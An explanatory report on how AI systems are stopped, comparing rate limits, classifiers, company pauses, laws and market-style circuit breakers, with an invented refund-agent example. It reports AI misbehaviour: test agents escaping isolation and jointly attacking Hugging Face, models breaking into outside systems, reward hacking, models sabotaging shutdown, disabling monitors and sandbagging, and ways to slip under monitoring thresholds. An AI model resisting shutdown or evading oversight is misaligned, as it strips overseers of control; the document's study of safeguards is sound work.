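Companies that sell access to AI models already stop requests, customers and connections automatically, many times a day, but these stops are narrow and usually short. People have decided on the broader stops, such as withdrawing a model or delaying the training of its successor, and nearly every law and bill on stopping AI also leaves the decision to people. A few researchers have proposed automatic halts that would cover many AI systems at once, some of them modeled on stock-market circuit breakers.

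### Stops that need no human decision

The simplest automatic stop is the usage limit. Companies that run AI models for customers over the internet, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, cap how many requests each customer may send per minute and how much text the model will process for them. They reject anything above the cap with an error message, regardless of its content. The allowance often refills continuously, so a customer with a limit of 60 requests a minute can send 60 at once and then one more each second. The main purposes are to share computing power among customers and prevent huge bills, but a limit also slows anyone who tries to misuse a model on a large scale.

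The software "circuit breaker" protects programs that depend on someone else's service. Suppose a shop's website passes customers' questions to an AI model, and the model stops responding. Each question then waits perhaps 30 seconds before it fails. Waiting questions pile up until the website itself stalls, and its repeated attempts swamp the model just as it recovers. A breaker prevents this by switching between three states, with names taken from electrical wiring:

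1. **Closed.** Requests pass through, and the breaker counts failures.
2. **Open.** Once failures reach a set level, for example half of the last 20 requests, the breaker blocks every request for 30 seconds. The website shows an apology or uses a backup model.
3. **Half-open.** After the wait, the breaker lets a few test requests through. If they succeed, it closes and traffic resumes. If they fail, it opens again, sometimes for longer.

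Engineers choose the numbers for each service. The trigger is a count of errors and delays, so a model that promptly returns dangerous answers will never set it off. (AI researchers also use "circuit breaker" for an unrelated training technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output.)

Other stops depend on content. Many providers run classifiers, programs that score each request, and often the answer too, for signs of danger. If the score is too high, the provider can refuse the request, cut off the answer partway, or have a weaker model answer instead. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how laws and companies stop AI systems, describes how Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Classifiers can trigger falsely, for example on a biology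 student's homework, and they can miss dangerous requests that someone has reworded.

Providers also suspend the accounts of customers who break their rules. This is usually only partly automatic: software finds suspicious accounts, and staff review at least the harder cases. According to Perez, a Chinese technical document on generative AI services requires providers to suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. This rule leaves less to judgement, but a person or a classifier still has to decide whether each entry is unlawful.

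### Stops that people decide

Like the market rules, company safety frameworks set thresholds in advance, but deciding whether a model has crossed one takes judgement. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of dangerous capability until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. Google DeepMind would withhold a model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. Anthropic's policy is to delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios about what its competitors are doing. Perez points out that none of these frameworks provides for stopping a model that customers are already using.

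OpenAI had to apply its threshold in August 2026, when its tests left it unable to rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company chose to pause only the internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. By contrast, everyone can see the second at which the S&P 500 falls 7 percent.

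Such stops can also go unnoticed outside the company. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back one model's training after finding that the model had learned to exploit the scoring of its training tasks, and in April it froze some of its training environments. It disclosed both only at the end of August.

Anthropic announced two larger stops on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026). The company had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend) and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That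 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Neither stop was triggered by a measurement crossing a published threshold.

Amodei calls a pause in all AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement. The group estimates from its model that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is roughly right, the delay matters mainly for the security work Anthropic does in the meantime.

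Amodei also wants legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such a limit could in principle work automatically, as price bands do, but lawmakers would first need an agreed way to measure how fast systems are improving.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from that model and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the method.

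That stop lasted almost three weeks. It affected many customers unconnected to the problem, because the company had no way to carry out a narrower stop. The department used export-control powers, and nobody had decided in advance what evidence would justify starting or ending the stop.

### Speed and scale in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The test involved about 1,200 agents, AI systems that can use software tools as well as write text. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

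Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez, who draws on the company's reports and on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. OpenAI could have stopped the agents, which Hugging Face could not do, but it did not yet know that they were behind the attack.

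Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that a faulty configuration had connected the tests to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. A rule that shut down any supposedly offline test at its first outside connection would not have needed anyone to work out what the models were doing, but it would have needed a working monitor outside the test, since the faulty configuration was itself a failure of the safeguards.

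Perez looked for stops in a much larger record, 1,213 cases of harm from a public database of AI incidents, which two language models had classified independently. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80 percent. A stop was possible in principle in 632 of those 972 cases, but 506 lacked the legal authority for it and the other 126 lacked the technology.

The pattern reversed for autonomous systems, where the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents, so the figure is weak evidence about agents like the ones in July. The database consists of reported harms and near misses. A filter that blocks a dangerous request usually leaves nothing to report, so the 80 percent figure does not show how often automatic stops work.

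Perez also lists six places where someone could stop a running agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips beneath them, and the power supply. Each stop leaves something running. If the provider stops the model, the agent's earlier instructions may still be carried out. If the agent loses one tool, its program may try another. No stop takes back an email or payment already sent. The July attack added a seventh place, the shared software store that the agents used to pass messages.

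### Laws and bills on stopping

Only seven of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed contain a binding requirement about stopping. None of the provisions described there halts an AI system because a measurement has crossed a preset line. The table includes the main laws as well as bills that had not passed by early December 2026:

| Law or proposal | What it would do | What sets off a stop |
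|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requires a stop function in high-risk systems | Judgement of the person overseeing the system |
| South Korea's informatisation law | Lets government agencies demand an emergency shutdown | An agency's finding of imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's AI law | Requires companies to fix, suspend or recall a system | A serious incident |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Require incident reports | No power to stop |
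| White House accord | Recommends internal controls and audits | No stop provision |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Requires developers to be able to shut systems down | Order from the Secretary of Homeland Security after a defined incident |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Gives the government emergency power to stop models | Serious and immediate danger |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Requires approval before release | Officials' refusal or a blocking order |
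| California PAUSE Act (not enacted) | Silences a companion chatbot until a person reviews the case | A user's second credible sign of crisis in 72 hours |

The EU AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. It does not define a safe state or let any public authority press the button. A company using such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. But the provider writes the instructions, and the company may have no independent way to find the danger. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

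AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and, from January 2027, within 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but neither law gives the office that receives the report any power to stop the model. A 72-hour deadline can help officials learn from an incident and warn others, but it is far too long for stopping something like the July attack while it is under way.

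The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, recommends four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could still address stopping.

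The July attack prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The largest developers would have to be able to stop a model from answering, end a customer's access, suspend a pattern of use, or shut a system down. A company could ask for reconsideration of an emergency order within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming, and recommends that emergency orders expire after a short period unless officials show a fresh need for them.

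The SAFE AI Act, which has support from both parties, would combine incident reporting and civil penalties with "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The same article describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as requiring approval before an advanced model's release, so it would apply mainly before a model is in use.

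A separate Senate draft would also let Washington block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic's proposed bill does set numerical thresholds, applying only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. These thresholds define how severe an outcome must be for the law to apply, and officials would still have to predict that outcome.

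The failed PAUSE Act, which covered companion chatbots, came closest to a trading pause. If a user showed a credible sign of crisis for the second time within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. The bill would have barred the operator from describing the pause as a punishment. The moderator would have been the operator's own employee or agent, so the company would have controlled the restart. Such a stop can also harm the person it is meant to protect, since a user in distress would have lost the conversation during a crisis.

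### Proposals modelled on market halts

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, contains the most detailed proposal for market-style halts. They expect that large numbers of AI agents will trade services with one another, and that the group may become far more capable than any one member. They want to keep this agent economy in a controlled environment with automatic circuit breakers, which could be triggered by a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group hoarding computing power, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

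The system would respond in tiers. At first it might raise transaction costs or limit the request rate of particular agents or parts of the market. At the highest tier it would pause all non-essential activity. Each halt would trigger an analysis of the anomaly, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

This is very close to a graduated automatic pause, but Tomašev and colleagues give no thresholds or durations. A 7 percent market-wide halt ends after 15 minutes, while this pause would last until the analysis was finished, and they warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate human reviewers. They would also withhold details of the monitoring from the agents to stop them from gaming it, whereas exchanges publish their thresholds every morning. According to the Brady report, advance knowledge was one of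 the benefits of a planned halt. Agents would find it harder to race towards a hidden trigger or stay just below it, but honest operators could not plan for it.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also proposes tiered circuit breakers for groups of agents and compares them to those of stock markets. Its framework suggests that the comparison fits some systems better than others. A company can stop all the agents in a system it runs alone. When several organisations share a system under agreed rules, no single member can stop everything, but the members can agree on who may. Agents on the open internet have no central authority. US stock exchanges are like the second case, with a shared rulebook and a regulator behind it.

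Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested halts on AI systems that trade shares. They gave three language models a position in a stock and then a fake news headline, and all three sold everything. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, a single fake headline crashed the price in every run. A trading pause modelled on the LULD Plan did not start in any of 300 such runs. This result applies only to the pause that follows a limit state, and the real Plan also blocks trades outside the price band.

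In another test, 400 agents that sold whenever prices fell deepened a simulated crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. Two safeguards on the agents' side removed both effects. One automatically froze an agent's orders without waiting for the language model to reason, and the other set a fixed loss limit outside the model. None of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed described a halt that bypasses the model. Simulated agents behave more alike than traders in a real market, so the size of the crashes is uncertain. The case for putting the stop outside the model is stronger, because a model misled by a false headline can't be relied on to decide whether to stop.

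Other proposals cover the whole industry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above agreed thresholds by controlling chips and the computing centres that house them. It cites financial regulation as one precedent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments would have to decide when to use it. The paper acknowledges that dangerous and harmless activity may be difficult to tell apart because both use the same equipment.

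Perez describes a different kind of automatic stop, in which chips work only while they hold a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. Letting the licence lapse could halt a system even when its operator refuses to, but the result depends on who controls renewal and what evidence they see. A fault in the renewal system could also shut down sound AI services all at once, much as one faulty data processor gave every venue the wrong price bands in June 2024.

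## Which parts of the market design would work for AI services?

The price band would transfer best to AI services. It blocks trades at bad prices while the rest of the market keeps running. A company can block an AI agent's dangerous actions in much the same way. The market-wide halt would transfer worst, because it depends on a number that everyone can see and accept. The other features would help with some AI failures but do little good, or even harm, with others.

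### Finding something to measure

Price is an unusually good trigger for market pauses. It is a single number, the exchanges publish it within moments, and anyone who wants to push it down has to sell real shares at low prices. Even so, one mistaken trade could set off the 2010 single-stock circuit breaker, and the exchanges later switched to a trigger based on quotes and five-minute average prices.

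No single number can represent the safety of a whole AI service as the S&P 500 represents the market. An operator can count things the system does, such as payments sent, files deleted or connections opened, and can use a classifier to estimate how dangerous each request is. Counts make the better trigger because they need less interpretation. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and that a separate, conventional program then sends it. That program can count such requests, and refuse them, whatever the model writes. But the normal count differs from one use to the next. Sending a thousand emails in a morning is normal for a newsletter but an emergency for someone's personal assistant.

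A pause triggered by measured harm would come late. According to Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would allow an emergency order in cases such as at least ten deaths, more than $100 million in losses, or an AI system trying to evade shutdown. By the time anyone has counted the deaths, a stop can only limit further damage. Evasion might show up sooner, but an official would have to judge what counts as evasion. The article also warns that officials could overreact to an anomaly and cut off an important business. It prefers limits on particular actions, such as a cap on each payment or a delay before a critical operation, because nobody then has to decide whether an AI system is out of control.

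### Staying under the threshold

A trader who wants to avoid a pause has to sell more slowly, which suits the price band's purpose of slowing a fall rather than preventing it. The same reasoning fails for an attacker, who does harm even when slow. If a company stops any account that reads more than 100 customer records an hour, someone who reads 99 an hour still gets 2,376 a day, and several times that with several accounts. The hourly limit is still useful because it gives staff more time to notice the theft, but it also needs a limit on the total, which the price bands do not have.

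The moving reference has a similar weakness. It keeps a price band useful as the price changes, whereas the triggers set in fixed points in 1988 became badly outdated. An AI service would need a moving reference too, since an online shop gives more refunds after Christmas than in June. But an attacker who controls the activity also controls its average. Suppose the rule allows 20 percent more activity than on the previous day, and the attacker adds 15 percent a day. After 30 days the activity is 66 times its original level and no alarm has sounded. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a proposal for halting AI agents, forbids a running system to change its own baseline. The safest arrangement is probably a reference that moves with the season within limits that only people can change.

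Unlike a stock, an AI system might also interfere with its own stop. Perez describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. In other experiments, models disabled the software that monitored them or deliberately failed tests of their abilities. Researchers designed these situations to provoke such behaviour, and the models often suspected a test, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks, models resisted shutdown about 16 percent of the time. That is still high enough to justify putting both the trigger and the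 stop where the model cannot reach them.

A limit can work and still hide a problem. If a program blocks every oversized payment, the record of completed payments looks normal even while the agent keeps trying to make them. For this reason, the monitors in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a mathematical study by two Federal Reserve researchers, track what an agent attempts as well as what it achieves. The price bands can hide attempts in the same way, because venues are not allowed to display offers below the lower band.

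### Harm that nobody can cancel

After the flash crash the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, which covered 5.5 million shares according to IT Brew (2025), and the shares and the money went back. Some harm by AI systems can also be reversed. A company can recover a mistaken payment or restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can recall a leaked medical record.

Nagaraj and Lee work out what this means for monitoring. In their model, an agent has a constant chance per day (the hazard rate, written Λ) of doing something instant and permanent. The chance that it happens at least once in T days is

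1 − e^(−ΛT)

The formula does not include monitoring. If the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a day, the chance of an event within a year is about 31 percent, however many monitors the company has. If the company cuts the rate to 0.01 percent a day, for instance by taking away some of the agent's permissions, the chance falls to about 3.6 percent.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that nobody can step in between the agent's decision and its permanent effect. A company can often create time to step in. If its payment program holds every large transfer for an hour, a monitor has an hour to catch a bad one. So the formula mainly identifies where monitoring is useless unless someone first slows the action down. Nagaraj and Lee's own examples of good practice are blocks set in advance. Trading firms check orders against hard limits before the orders reach an exchange, and a cautious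 company removes a customer-service agent's power to make payments instead of watching how the agent uses it.

The single-stock circuit breaker acted only after a bad trade, so in April 2013 the exchanges began to replace it with price bands that block such trades. The argument for blocking first is stronger for AI services, which may not be able to undo a harmful response the way exchanges could cancel a bad trade.

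### An invented example with three levels

In this invented example, a company sells an AI agent to online shops. The agent answers customers' emails and issues refunds. A thousand shops use it, and each shop's copy is one deployment. The example's three levels correspond roughly to the price band, the trading pause and the market-wide halt.

| Level | What sets it off | What stops | How it ends |
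|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A refund above $200, or one that would take the shop's refunds for the day above $5,000 | That refund | The shop's staff approve or refuse it |
| One deployment | The shop's agent fails an hourly check for unusual behaviour, which includes blocked refunds | The agent at that shop; staff answer the emails | After an hour, at half the usual limits; after a second failure, when a person allows it |
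| Whole service | At least ten shops fail the same check, and a separately built monitor agrees | The agent at all 1,000 shops | A named manager restarts it, a few shops at a time |

The first level provides most of the protection. The shop can use it without knowing why an agent is trying to issue a $900 refund, and it takes a few minutes of someone's time.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists five steps that can be taken with real AI systems: restricting particular users, limiting how often they can use the model, removing a capability, forbidding a type of use, and shutting the model down. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a briefing from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, advises officials to look for the least disruptive step that will end the incident. It adds that the organisation able to take that step may not be the one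 that built the model. For example, a cloud company can disconnect a chip and a network operator can block an address.

Limits should also vary between deployments, as the bands vary between tiers. The LULD Plan sorts securities mainly by size and trading volume, which poorly predicted which funds would pause on 24 August 2015. Sorting AI deployments by number of users would be a similar mistake. A small firm's agent that can move money from the firm's bank account needs tighter limits than a popular chatbot that can only write text. The exchanges update their list of Tier 1 funds twice a year, but an agent's powers change as soon as its owner connects it to a new tool, so the limits should be attached to each tool.

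Pausing a deployment is also harder than pausing a stock, because an agent may have started other agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent in charge pass any shutdown signal to its sub-agents. In case the signal fails, they would also cap the number of sub-agents and have each one shut itself down after a set time.

### False alarms and the short wait

Suppose the hourly check wrongly fails a healthy deployment 0.1 percent of the time. With 1,000 shops and 24 checks a day, that makes about 24 false pauses a day. Each shop would lose its agent for an hour roughly once every six weeks, which is probably tolerable. The false pauses would be worse for the people who investigate them. If one shop a week has a real fault, they will look into about 168 false pauses for each real one, and people who nearly always find nothing tend to investigate less carefully.

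The stock market waits 15 seconds before pausing trading, which reduces the number of pauses. In 2025 about 11 percent of limit states became trading pauses. If a waiting period filtered the false alarms equally well, the 24 false pauses a day would fall to about 2.7, and each shop would have one about once a year.

A wait would probably help less in an AI service than in a market. In a limit state, the wait gives buyers time to arrive, which fixes the problem, but waiting doesn't repair a faulty agent. A second check may also repeat the first one's mistake. If a shop has just recalled a faulty toaster, its refunds will be unusually high both now and an hour from now, so the false alarm survives the wait. An attacker who knows about the wait can pause the attack until the second check has passed. In the worst case, the wait and second check keep the false alarms and discard the real ones.

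Waiting before a pause can also increase losses. Without the first level of limits, an agent that issued a $200 refund every ten seconds would pay out $72,000 during an hour's wait. With the daily limit, the loss stops at $5,000. The stock market's wait does little harm for the same reason, because nobody may trade outside the price band during it. An AI service that copies the limit state's wait also needs to restrict the suspicious activity until the wait ends.

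AI services may do better to stop first and use the wait to decide how serious the stop is. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* proposes something close to this. If a measurement goes over its threshold and soon falls back, the system recovers by itself. If the measurement stays over for the whole of a set period, the system no longer controls what happens next. In the shop example, 24 false pauses would still begin each day, but about 21 of them would end almost at once if a second check followed within a minute and filtered as well as the limit state does.

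No setting avoids the trade-off between false alarms and speed. In the detection theory that Nagaraj and Lee apply, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 lengthens the average time to detect a real problem by about a third, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the odds against a false alarm. They add that the time to detect a problem plus the time to react must be shorter than the time the system takes to leave its safe limits, a condition that is easy to check in principle. If detection and reaction take longer, adjusting the threshold won't help, and the operator has to restrict the agent beforehand.

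False alarms would do the most damage at the third level. If they struck shops independently, ten or more shops would have one in the same hour about once in a thousand years. But all 1,000 shops use the same check, and a faulty update to it could pause them all at once, much as one data processor gave every venue the wrong bands in June 2024. They might also all pause on the first working day after Christmas. A second monitor protects against shared false alarms and missed dangers only if it works differently from the first. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding monitors with the same blind spot does not help detect dangers within it.

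### How long to stop, and how to start again

A pause of fixed length suits the stock market because much of the problem resolves with time. During a fifteen-minute halt, investors read the news and send in the orders the market lacked. A fixed pause alone would not fix an AI agent that has received a malicious instruction, because the agent will still have the instruction when the pause ends.

A fixed pause should work for one kind of AI failure, the accidental loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidental losses from adversarial ones. In an accidental loss, systems react to one another too fast for people to follow, as trading programs did in 2010, and the trouble ends once something breaks the loop. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers with a quick reset for these cases. In an adversarial loss, an AI system is working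 against its operators, and Gruetzemacher wants each measure to stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because an early restart would bring back the original problem. An operator may not know in the first minutes which kind of failure it faces, so an automatic restart should at least depend on a passed check.

A time limit is still useful as a deadline for a decision. When the US government's order took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, customers had no date by which anyone had to renew or lift the order.

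AI services resemble markets least at the restart. A reopening auction combines thousands of people's orders into a price at which trading can resume. Customers' eagerness to use an AI agent again does not show whether it is safe. The nearest substitute is a gradual return. Gruetzemacher suggests that systems come back in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until someone has confirmed that the threat is over, and Anthropic restored its two models in stages.

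A backlog can cause trouble when an AI service restarts, as it did when stocks reopened. In 2015, leftover sell orders sometimes pushed a reopened stock straight back to its price band. A refund agent that returns to 300 waiting emails could issue a burst of refunds and fail its next check. To prevent this, staff could clear the backlog themselves, or the agent could work through it at a set speed.

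Stopping an AI service can also interrupt an agent partway through a task. A share trade either happens or does not, but an agent might have cancelled a customer's old flight and not yet booked the new one. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the leak it was supposed to prevent, so trained operators shut the equipment down in a set order. An agent needs something similar, such as a rule that it finishes or reverses the current step before it stops. The short delay makes sense for flight bookings, but not for an agent that is breaking into someone's computers.

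### People who depend on the service

Every trading halt shuts out people who need to trade, but they all lose the same thing and can prepare because the rules set the length of most halts in advance. The losses from an AI stop vary far more. A student may lose an hour, while a company whose product depends on the model may lose that product. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to faults in AI models after release, warns that a shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic damage in some industries.

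The stop can also come without warning. On the evening of 12 June, Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a test message about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57:59 p.m. New York time. A minute later the request failed, with an error message instructing users to switch to an older model, Opus 4.8. That was a reasonable fallback for most people. Price bands offer nothing as good, because being able to sell one stock is little help to a seller who needs to sell another. But a business whose software relied on the stronger model would have learned of the stop from the error message. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for such a shutdown.

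Gruetzemacher argues that an AI circuit breaker should fail safe, meaning that the system disconnects if the breaker itself is damaged. This is sensible for the refund agent. But disconnecting a system that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to see first may be more dangerous than leaving it running, unless staff can take over at once. The operator of each deployment should therefore decide in advance what a safe stopped state is.

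### One rule for every provider

A trading pause works only if every venue observes it. When the NYSE slowed trading in some stocks on 6 May 2010, orders went to other venues. Users of AI services can leave even more easily. Someone blocked by one company for trying to write malicious software can open an account with another within minutes, or download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run and no provider can shut off. If open models are weaker, a rule that binds the large providers would still slow such users down, but it would not stop them as a trading pause stops trading.

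A common minimum rule has a second justification. *Deployment Corrections* warns that a company that shuts down a model for safety reasons may fall behind less cautious competitors. If all providers had to pause under the same conditions, each would lose less ground by being cautious.

If the fault lies in one company's model, though, uniformity becomes a drawback, because stopping every provider would take away customers' fallback. Customers who switch providers escape the faulty model, whereas traders who switch venues are still trading the same stock. Nagaraj and Lee recommend, for a related reason, limiting how far the financial system depends on any single model. Their calculations suggest that when many agents run on one underlying model, a single fault can hit all of them together, and adding more agents does not spread the risk.

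AI companies could usefully copy the way the market announces pauses. When one exchange declares a pause, the data processor sends the notice to every venue within moments. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several organisations to act together, and someone has to know how to reach each of them. A shared warning channel would help even if each company kept its own thresholds. The market's communication also has a weak point, since CME still learned of the March 2020 halts by conference call.

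### Rehearsal and revision

Rehearsals found faults in the market's rules that no one had noticed on paper, including incompatible plans for reopening after a 20 percent fall. AI operators can rehearse more easily, because they can run a drill on a copy of the system or on a few deployments. A drill would show whether a stop reaches every sub-agent and which stops are missing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A drill in which staff had to cut off users of one nationality would have exposed that gap, although a company might not have thought to rehearse that case.

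Drills should include false commands too. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. Stock exchanges avoid this problem because they send halt messages through a channel that strangers cannot write to.

A rehearsal is a better test of the machinery around an AI system than of the system itself, because a model that recognises a drill may behave better than it would in a real stop. Perez also cites research by Orseau and Armstrong showing that some systems that learn by trial and error can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid them or to seek them out. Drills should therefore test stops that work without the model's cooperation.

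AI operators can use controlled comparisons to revise their pause rules, which the exchanges never did with the price bands. The company in the invented example could randomly assign 500 shops a 15-minute pause and the other 500 an hour-long pause, then compare the number of repeat failures after a few months. It could compare thresholds in the same way, as long as the first level of limits kept the losses small.

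The results would not stay valid for long. The exchanges kept their first thresholds for eight years, but an AI company may replace its model within months, and the old threshold may not suit the new model. Fewer alarms could also mean either better behaviour or better concealment, because, as Perez notes, a more capable system might misbehave only where it expects to escape notice. A quiet year in the S&P 500 does not raise this doubt, because a crash in the index would be visible to everyone.

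### Fixed rules or judgement

The first argument for fixed rules is speed, because an AI agent can take hundreds of actions while a manager reads the first alert. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking conference that relying on a person to supervise every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic", as Computer Weekly reported.

People also hesitate. Perez tells of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, with his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. An AI company's staff would be better trained than those riders, but they would have their own reasons to wait. *Deployment Corrections* expects companies to become less willing to withdraw a model as more products come to depend on it.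 With a rule fixed in advance, the decision doesn't fall to whoever would have to explain the lost revenue. Such a rule also lets customers plan, and it avoids an argument during the emergency about what evidence is enough. Anthropic and the US government were still having that argument after Fable 5 had gone offline.

One objection to automatic pause rules is that a rule covers only what its author thought of. OpenAI, for example, had meant to isolate the test agents that joined forces in July 2026, and a company that believes its agents cannot communicate has little reason to limit their messages. The objection is strong against rules that describe known attacks but weaker against rules about boundaries, because a rule that stops any supposedly offline test at its first outside connection works however the agent got out. Some harm crosses no boundary, though. A chatbot can give dangerous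 advice in calm, ordinary sentences without sending unusual payments or opening forbidden connections, and someone has to read what it wrote to see the problem.

The exchanges faced a small version of this problem in the straddle state, and backed up the automatic rule with a manual pause. AI operators could likewise let staff stop more than the rule requires at any time, but require a second person's agreement and a written reason to cancel an automatic stop. Staff would have less flexibility when an alarm is false, which seems acceptable when the stop covers only one action or one deployment.

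Automatic triggers suit the broadest stops less well, because a false alarm could do as much damage as the danger they are meant to prevent. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for widespread emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply, and would leave those decisions to the highest political authorities after very careful verification. The exception would be a breaker with an extreme threshold, for cases where people could no longer carry out a shutdown themselves.

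Even where people must decide, lawmakers can set part of the procedure beforehand. Klaassen and Frazier, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), complain that current proposals leave it unclear who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Lawmakers could settle who gives the order and how soon it expires without predicting new kinds of failure. The grounds for the order are harder to write down, and for failures nobody has yet seen they will probably remain a matter of judgement.
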